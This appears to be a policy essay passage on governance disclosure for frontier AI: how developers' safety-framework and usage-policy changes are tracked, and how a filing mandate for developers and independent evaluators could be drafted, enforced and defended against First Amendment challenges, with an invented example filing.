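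In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as a high cyber risk. The group argued that, because of this risk level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

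Either reading might be defensible, but OpenAI explained its interpretation when it released a model that benefited from it, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had always read the rule that way. A dated record of that interpretation from six months earlier would have made OpenAI's case much stronger.

OpenAI announced a larger revision on 18 August 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which largely dated from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. It said the tighter safety measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to Astra, which had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber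 capabilities.

Much of what OpenAI did that month clearly tightened its safeguards. It had paused much of its work on Astra, and it began requiring stronger monitoring of advanced models that use external tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. But a sceptic could object that the worst time to change a threshold is when a model is about to cross it. To answer this, OpenAI would have to publish the old and new thresholds side by side and say how Astra scored against each.

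The August announcement fills one field that developers usually leave blank, because it shows that the rewrite was under way before the new text appeared. But the new monitoring requirements applied before OpenAI had finished the rewrite, so a reader of the framework would not have known about them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, also describes safeguards for each stage from research to release. A developer can stop following practices described in a post without editing its framework.

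### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm and named weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. The version published that day still prohibited using OpenAI's services to harm people or develop weapons but no longer mentioned the military.

In the note accompanying its new policy, OpenAI said the update made the rules clearer and gave more guidance on specific services. When The Intercept asked about the missing words two days later, a spokesperson said some national security uses fitted the company's mission, such as its cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At Davos the following week, an executive said many people had read the old wording as a blanket ban that ruled out uses OpenAI considered beneficial.

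These reasons are compatible, but a reader could have learned only from the later ones that the company's position on military customers had changed. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly ruled out military use, whereas the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. A ban on developing weapons would not obviously stop an army from using a model to plan supplies or write software.

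The fields for the old text, the new text and the date of publication are easy to fill, partly because the Internet Archive saved the earlier page. OpenAI has not published the date it made the decision, the names of the people who approved it or any exceptions it had granted under the old wording. Exceptions matter here because DARPA had announced OpenAI as a partner in its cybersecurity competition in August 2023, five months before OpenAI removed its ban on military use. OpenAI may have thought that defensive research did not count as military use, or it may have made an exception.

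Anthropic gave customers more warning of its most recent changes. It announced a new usage policy on 8 October 2026, and Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that the policy took effect on 12 November, which gave outsiders 35 days to object. Most press coverage concerned a ban on sustained cruelty to Anthropic's models, but according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the revision also seems to clarify the rules on weapons and surveillance.

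### What independent trackers do

Outsiders have found many of these changes by saving copies of developers' documents and comparing them. The Midas Project watches companies' websites for unannounced edits. METR has compared the published safety frameworks of a dozen companies, which helps readers see whether a company that drops a rule now commits to as much as its competitors or to less.

The method takes little work and does not rely on the developer's summary. For example, Anthropic's policy page describes the changes of March 2025 as minor updates and mentions a new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The page leaves out another change, recorded in the policy's changelog, in which Anthropic dropped an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

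But trackers work from the published text. If a tracker saves a page on 3 May and again on 17 May, it can show that the page was edited between those dates, but not when the company decided to edit it. It also cannot detect a waiver, or a private understanding that a rule means less than it seems to. Zinner's comparison was unusually precise because Anthropic had made its statements in filings to the SEC, which keeps a dated copy of each version. Developers' websites are less dependable records because developers can move or replace pages at any time.

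METR could go further than other trackers because Anthropic gave it internal data and access to staff. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### Comparing changes with launches and contracts

Outsiders can compare a change record with the dates of model launches and large contracts. This lets them count how often the developer loosened a rule shortly before a launch or contract that the old rule might have obstructed.

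On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard, which it was preparing to apply for the first time, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, pointed out the timing. Anthropic called the revision minor, saying that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger from weapons was large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. The timing suggests that the coming launch prompted the change, but it does not show whether Anthropic was correcting a badly drafted standard or avoiding one it could not meet.

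Changes to safety commitments also fall shortly before launches by coincidence more often than people expect. Suppose a developer launches 12 models in 24 months, and a researcher looks for changes in the 30 days before each launch. If these windows do not overlap, they cover 360 of 730 days, or about 49%. A change made on a random date therefore has an almost even chance of falling inside a window and looking suspicious. For four unrelated changes, the chance that all fall inside the windows is about 6% (0.49⁴), and the chance that at least three do is about 30%.

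Chance matches become more likely as the researcher considers more events. Adding six large contracts, with 30-day windows that don't overlap each other or the existing ones, would raise the coverage to 74% of days. All four changes would then fall inside a window about 30% of the time. Checking several companies has a similar effect. If six developers each had the launch schedule above and made four unrelated changes, there would be a 31% chance that at least one made all four just before launches. A journalist who wrote only about that company would seem to have found a pattern.

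Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the events and the length of the window before they look at the dates. They can also compare how often a developer tightens and loosens its rules before launches. If the two are about equally common, the changes probably happen because launches make people reread the rules. There would still be few changes to study, and the dates would have to be right. In the invented example about testing time, the board approved the change eight days before the launch, but a researcher who used the publication date would have missed it.

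Events can overlap so closely that no time window can separate them. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on the same day that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei to demand fewer limits on military use of Claude. Some readers connected the two, but the pause commitment did not concern military use. Anthropic's military restrictions were in its usage policy, and it refused to lift them. The rewrite that removed the pause commitment was also large enough that it must have taken more than a day.

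A 30-day window would miss any link between OpenAI's change on military use and its Defense Department contract, which came about a year and a half after the company removed its ban. The change may still have been necessary for the contract, since a company that bans military use is unlikely to be negotiating a defense contract.

Disclosure duties can also affect when companies make statements. Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic stated that it had met its research threshold. Potential liability for a misleading prospectus is a more plausible explanation than commercial interest, since the company had little commercial reason to give investors alarming news just before selling shares.

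### Loosening for good reasons

The timing of a change cannot prove its motive, even when it coincides exactly with a launch, and some rules should be loosened. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its main safety evaluations from three months to six, and admitted that its latest evaluations had been three days late under the old rule. A critic could say that the company had broken a promise and then weakened it, but Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been testing better.

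The explanation is believable, and outsiders could partly check it. If Anthropic was right, evaluations after October 2024 should have been more thorough, with fewer of the gaps it had admitted to in earlier ones. A change record could include such a prediction alongside the developer's reason for the change, so that readers could check a year later whether testing had improved.

Publicizing every loosening could also encourage vaguer rules, because a developer that expects bad headlines whenever it relaxes a precise rule may prefer rules it never has to change. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved in this direction for future models, replacing lists of required controls with a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic says the lists had proved too rigid, and it may be right. But when a rule is that general, most of the important decisions are about what counts as a strong enough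 argument. The policy has its responsible scaling officer make judgement calls on interpretation, while Anthropic's promise to publish changes covers only the text. For rules like this, outsiders would learn more from a dated list of the officer's main interpretations than from another redline.

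## Drafting the mandate and checking compliance

To obtain the records described so far, a legislature would first have to decide who must file them. It would also have to give someone else the means to notice errors.

### Who files

Both the developer and the evaluator should file, because a developer does not know an evaluator's total income and so could not report what share of it the developer provides. Two filings also let the regulator check one account against the other. The main alternative is to put the whole duty on developers, which have legal departments and are few enough for a small agency to monitor.

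The $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 is easy to check, but it would miss a company that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act would miss it too, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. A mandate could cover any frontier developer that had either $500 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

Size is a poor test of which evaluators should have to disclose, because a release can depend on a report written by two people. The duty could instead fall on anyone who evaluates a developer or its models under an agreement with that developer. Academics and journalists who test public models on their own would be exempt. Small evaluators could use a shorter form. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest that a small IVO might need only detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, not a compliance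 team.

### When they file

A full filing once a year, with updates after important events, would probably be enough. Quarterly filing would catch changes without anyone having to judge their importance, but a small evaluator would have to fill out four mostly repetitive forms a year.

| Event | Who files | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation starts, changes scope or ends early | Both | 10 days |
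| A new payment or contract raises the developer's share of the evaluator's income by five percentage points | Both | 10 days |
| A member of the evaluation team accepts a job at the developer, up to a year after the report | Both | 10 days |
| A director or trustee joins, leaves or acquires a conflict | Developer | 10 days |
| The developer loosens a constraint or grants a waiver | Developer | Before it takes effect |
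| The developer tightens a constraint | Developer | 10 days afterwards |
| The evaluator publishes a report | Both | The same day, to confirm or correct earlier entries |

The deadline for loosening a constraint is much stricter than the 30 days that state laws now allow. Emergencies usually call for tighter constraints, such as a block on a newly discovered attack, so the deadline should rarely keep developers from acting quickly. If a developer needs to loosen a constraint at once, it could file the old and new text immediately and complete the rest of the change record within ten days. A change that loosens one part of a constraint and tightens another should count as loosening.

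### What the public sees

Filings should be published by default, with a reason for every exception. Keeping them confidential by default, as with rating agencies' confidential exhibits, may make filers more candid, but outsiders then have to trust that the regulator reads what it receives.

| Information | Public | Regulator-only |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's income | Total income, and the amount and type of support from each developer | Names of donors with no known tie to a developer |
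| Donors' stakes in developers | The range for look-through dependence | Each donor's holdings |
| Evaluation team | Names of those who sign; the whole team's holdings, in bands | Full list of names, account statements and job talks |
| Evaluation contract | Compulsory sentences on scope, access and publication | Full text |
| Developer's finances | Revenue by type of customer and sales channel; large owners | Customers' names; lenders' and investors' conditions |
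| Developer's board | Interests in bands, committee powers and decisions on releases | Committee papers and full evaluation reports |
| Constraints | The change record, including the number of waivers | Details of waivers that would endanger security |

Kalkar and colleagues would give the full evaluation report to the company and the body that oversees evaluators. Anyone resolving a dispute would get the relevant parts, and the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits.

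Exceptions can easily defeat a rule that reports are published by default. Since 2018 Oregon has required drug manufacturers to report the costs, revenue and reasons behind large price rises. A state agency publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. In the federal appeals court opinion *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Lucy Koh (2025) noted that by May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. The agency had never published any information claimed as a trade secret.

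An AI mandate could limit such claims in four ways:

- by listing facts that can never be trade secrets, such as payment totals, shareholdings and dates;
- by requiring a separate claim for each field, with the specific harm that publication would cause;
- by ending each claim after two years unless the filer renews it;
- by marking in the public version where something is missing.

A requirement to state the specific harm would not be unusual. When xAI challenged a California law on AI training data, the judge found its trade-secret argument too "generalized", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the summaries the law requires.

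### Who signs and who checks

The developer's chief executive should sign its filing, and the chair of its safety committee should sign the parts about the board. The director and the lead author should sign for the evaluator. A compliance officer would know the paperwork better, but could more plausibly deny knowing about an informal promise between executives. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of listed American companies have had to certify their companies' accounts for much the same reason.

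The regulator should compare all filings automatically and examine a random sample in depth. If it examined 20% of evaluators each year, an evaluator that hid a tie for five years would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being selected at least once. Kalkar and colleagues would add high-consequence evaluations and cases that prompt credible complaints to the sample.

Private accountants could do this work, and they already know how to trace payments. But if the filer chose and paid them, they would have the same kind of conflict of interest that the mandate is meant to expose. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body might hire specialists more easily than a state agency could, but the legislature would first have to create and fund it.

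### When a filing is false or missing

The draft should name the agency that will enforce the mandate and state the penalties for violating it. California's training-data law has no enforcement provision, so enforcement depends on whether the attorney general chooses to sue under a general unfair competition law.

If a filing is missing, the regulator could first send a notice and add the filer to a public list of overdue filings. After ten days, it could charge a daily fine of 0.01% of the filer's annual revenue. That comes to $50,000 a day for a developer with $500 million in revenue, $5 million for one with $50 billion, and $800 for an evaluator with $8 million. A fixed fine would be simpler and avoid arguments about revenue, but an amount that a small evaluator could survive would be too small to deter a large developer.

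The FDA has never collected a fine for late trial results, so the draft should include a consequence that needs no lawsuit. An evaluation would not count towards any legal duty to undergo an audit while the developer's or the evaluator's filing was missing. This would give the developer a reason to make sure that the evaluator filed too.

Penalties for false filings need more care, because most false filings will be mistakes. Filers who correct an error within 30 days of finding it should not be fined. Someone who knowingly signs a false statement should be fined personally and barred from signing future filings. An evaluator that makes serious or repeated errors could lose new assignments and eventually its designation, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest for poor-quality work. Penalising every error equally would discourage people from reporting their own mistakes, although it would spare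 the regulator from proving intent.

### Checking filings against each other

A regulator can find many omissions by comparing documents that different people prepared.

| Comparison | What an omission would look like | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's payments and evaluator's receipts | The developer lists a $500,000 payment that the evaluator does not | The money left in December and arrived in January |
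| Evaluator's list of payers and its tax return | The payers add up to $7.2 million, but the return shows $8.1 million | The return covers a different 12 months |
| Staff declarations and the developer's share records | A researcher who declared nothing appears as an option holder | Two people have the same name |
| Change record and archived copies | The framework's text changed overnight, but the record has no entry | Someone corrected a spelling mistake |
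| Evaluator's sending date and the board committee's receipt | The report reached the committee 12 days after the evaluator sent it | The developer was checking it for security risks |

To make their payment reports comparable, the developer and evaluator must use the same identification numbers and calendar year, and record each payment on the day the cash moves. If both leave out a payment, the evaluator's tax return or audited accounts may still show more income than it disclosed. If the money went through a foundation, the totals may match, because the evaluator would list the foundation as the payer. The regulator would then need the foundation's records to trace the money to the developer.

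Staff declarations need checking because even trained professionals get them wrong. In 2000, the SEC published an investigation of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had asked its staff to report breaches of the independence rules. Nearly half of its partners reported at least one. Random checks then showed that more than three-quarters of the partners had failed to report at least one breach.

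If a developer is private, the regulator could send it the evaluation team's names and ask it to check them against its share and option records. Those records would not identify people who had invested through a fund. This check also works badly for listed companies, because brokers usually hold American investors' shares under another name. For a listed developer such as Anthropic, the regulator would have to ask a random sample of the evaluator's staff for their brokerage statements.

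To keep the change record, the regulator could save each developer's framework, usage policy and charter every day and compute a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Independent trackers already save copies, but a government archive would continue even if volunteers lost interest. Developers should also deposit every new version, so that they could not blame a discrepancy on a faulty copy.

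### Objections and replies

**Trade secrets and security.** Most of the disclosure fields concern money, people and dates, and reveal little about how a model works. But a full list of evaluators could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to target, and an agency that held every contract would attract hackers. Inspectors could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's premises without taking copies. The regulator could still detect later changes if inspectors recorded a cryptographic hash of each document.

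**Cost to small evaluators.** If a filing takes 120 hours a year at $80 an hour, the $9,600 cost is 0.12% of income for an evaluator with $8 million, but 1.9% for one with $500,000. NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, warned that demand for evaluators who meet the strictest independence requirements could exceed supply and raise prices, but that risk comes mainly from banning ties rather than requiring their disclosure. The regulator could reduce the cost of filing by having developers enter their payments first, so that evaluators would only have to confirm or correct them.

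The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed California's SB 813 two weeks before it became law. It argued that the scheme was premature because auditing methods were still immature and the state had not decided which uses of AI needed outside checks. It also objected that the bill set no minimum experience for independent verification organisations, although customers and courts might trust an organisation because the state had designated it. Finally, it argued that companies might feel compelled to buy an audit because courts could consider it as evidence.

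These are reasonable objections to official designation, but they apply less to disclosure. Companies can report who paid for a test even if the science of AI testing is immature. If designated evaluators vary as much in quality as the alliance fears, customers need to know about their ties even more. The alliance has a stronger case for common standards, since developers should not have to calculate the same payment differently for each state.

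Scholl argues that verifiers competing for developers' business will do the minimum that the government requires while competing on speed and cost. A tidy filing could give false assurance by making such a verifier look trustworthy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools. Both criticisms are largely right. The regulator should therefore never award a seal of independence, and the law should forbid filers from advertising that the regulator has approved them. Disclosure should also not delay payment reforms or rules that require developers to fix what evaluators find.

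The agency could be captured by the industry it regulates, because it would need staff who understand frontier AI, and many of them would come from developers or evaluators or hope to work there later. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about risk, so the problem isn't only financial. Officials should file the same declarations as evaluators, and computers should draw the random samples. The agency should also publish its decisions on confidentiality claims, so that outsiders can see whether it ever refuses one. Capture could also produce rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which is another reason to have a short form.

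### Compelled speech

American courts treat a duty to publish information as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. In Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, the authors describe three standards that courts may apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws pass.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
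- Under the *Zauderer* standard, a "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosure need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

The last standard comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but omitted that they might still owe court costs. Courts disagree about how far the standard extends beyond misleading advertisements.

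In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply *Zauderer* to a rule on minerals that might have financed war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court struck down a requirement that companies state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free", but companies still had to investigate and report where their minerals came from. An AI mandate should therefore require an evaluator to report, for example, that a developer provides 30% of its income, but should not require the evaluator to call itself "not independent".

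In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court suggested that a state could still require companies to disclose their existing policies. By the same reasoning, a mandate could probably require a developer to disclose the text and dates of its safety framework, but would be harder to defend if it required the developer to discuss whether the framework dealt adequately with political manipulation.

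Two later Ninth Circuit rulings give drafters more specific guidance. Koh's 2025 opinion upheld Oregon's drug-price reports under intermediate scrutiny, including the duty to explain price rises, because the reports contained economic information about products on sale. This offers some support for requiring developers to explain changes to safety commitments, although safety is arguably a more contested subject than price. The ruling may not last, because PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, asked the Supreme Court to review it, and xAI (2026) filed a supporting brief. In June the court asked for the federal government's view (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

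On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found that requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to predict how climate change would affect their business, probably violated the First Amendment. The ruling was preliminary, and National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes that either side could seek a rehearing.

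The distinction matters for look-through because a donor's shareholdings, unlike the evaluator's receipts, are not facts about the evaluator's own operations. A safer draft would require the evaluator to disclose only what the donor had told it and whether the donor had refused to answer. The draft should also put look-through in a separate section and state that the rest remains in force if a court strikes that section down. The climate case went back to the lower court partly because it was unclear whether the valid and invalid parts of one law could be separated.

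A nonprofit evaluator that charges no fee may also be able to argue in its defence that its reports are not commercial speech. Developers plainly sell a product, so a cautious legislature would get as much information as it could from them.

### The challenge to California's AI disclosure law

The first major test of these principles for AI is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, the California law on training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries the law requires are commercial speech because they help the public choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny but, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, thought it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary.

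xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. If xAI did win a broad ruling, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports, the transparency rules in SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act could also be at risk. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in Illinois or New York, but judges there might find them persuasive.

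According to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that *Zauderer* should cover only disclosures that prevent deception in advertising. In case courts agree, a mandate could also require any developer that tells customers independent evaluators have checked its model to publish the evaluators' names, what it paid them and who controlled the report. Legislators should first collect examples of misleading claims, because in the climate case the court found that California had not shown that companies' statements were routinely misleading.

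xAI also argues that publishing trade secrets would take its property without compensation. The drug companies' similar argument failed in the Oregon case. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed with the majority on this point because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception. An AI mandate should warn filers in advance about what the agency may publish, and should apply to contracts signed after it becomes law.

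### Donor privacy

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is the main obstacle to collecting donors' names. California had required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. The state was supposed to keep these lists confidential but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 online. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to investigate fraud.

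Confidential filing alone would therefore not save an AI mandate. The mandate should apply only to evaluators that have agreements with developers, and it should cover only donors who give more than a set share of the evaluator's income, such as 5%. The regulator should use the donors' names in every review, so that it can show why it needs them.

A donor could also remain anonymous if the evaluator counted the whole gift in the upper look-through figure. For an evaluator with $8 million in income, an anonymous gift of $1 million would raise that figure by 12.5 percentage points. Readers would see the uncertainty without learning the donor's name. An evaluator that wanted a lower figure could ask the donor for permission to disclose more.

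### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override (pre-empt) state AI laws. Kalkar and colleagues list a federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would pre-empt some of them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. His order also started a process that could lead to a federal disclosure standard. An executive order cannot cancel state laws by itself, but lawsuits could delay them for years.

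A state could reduce the risk by accepting an equivalent federal filing in place of its own. It could also use long-standing state powers, such as registering charities and licensing professions. Purchasing may be the safest option, since a state has more freedom in choosing its own suppliers than in regulating everyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audit requirements into public procurement, and a state could likewise refuse to buy a model unless the developer and its evaluators had filed their disclosures. This would not affect developers that sell nothing to the state.

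### A model filing

Larkfield AI and the Ostler Institute are invented. Larkfield is a private frontier developer, and Ostler is a nonprofit that evaluated its L-4 model. Their public filing for 2028 might look like this:

| Field | Larkfield AI | Ostler Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation fees | Paid $1.8 million | Received $1.8 million |
| General-use computing credits | Gave $600,000 | Received $600,000 |
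| Other payments | $500,000 to Ostler Training, a subsidiary of Ostler | None |
| Evaluator's total income | – | $8 million, including credits but not Ostler Training |
| Evaluation team's stakes in Larkfield | No match for the six names in its share records | None declared; one member has money in a private technology fund |
| Control of the report | Could request security redactions but not block publication | Same; accepted two of three requests |
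| Key dates | Released L-4 on 9 May; safety committee received the full report on 14 May | Sent the full report to Larkfield's managers on 2 May |
| Safety committee's stakes in suppliers | Two members have none; the third has a family trust and has not listed its holdings | – |
| Changes to the safety framework | One, on 3 April: more time for outside tests | – |
| Withheld from the public | Contract text; two security passages | Names of four donors |
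| Signed by | Chief executive; safety committee chair | Director; lead author |

A reviewer at the regulator then checks the two organisations' public claims. She marks a claim "supported" if a document that could have disproved it agrees with it, "contradicted" if a reliable document conflicts with it, and "undetermined" if the document she needs is missing. A signed assurance from the person who made the claim is not enough to mark it "supported".

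| Claim | Finding | Document that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Ostler: "Less than a third of our income came from Larkfield." | Contradicted | Larkfield's list of payments |
| Ostler: "Nobody on our team had a financial interest in Larkfield." | Undetermined | The technology fund's list of investments, which is missing |
| Ostler: "Larkfield could not block our report." | Supported | The evaluation contract, in the regulator-only filing |
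| Larkfield: "Our safety committee read the full report before release." | Contradicted | The committee's log of documents received |
| Larkfield: "Our safety committee has no financial ties to our suppliers." | Undetermined | The family trust's list of holdings, which is missing |
| Larkfield: "We did not weaken the text of our safety framework in 2028." | Supported | The regulator's archived copies |

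Larkfield provided 30% of Ostler's income ($2.4 million of $8 million), according to Ostler's own figures. The share rises to 34% ($2.9 million of $8.5 million) with the training contract, which was the subsidiary's only income. Ostler may have forgotten to include its subsidiary, so the reviewer gives it 30 days to correct the filing without a penalty. She also asks Larkfield why its safety committee received the report five days after the release, and asks both organisations for the missing lists.
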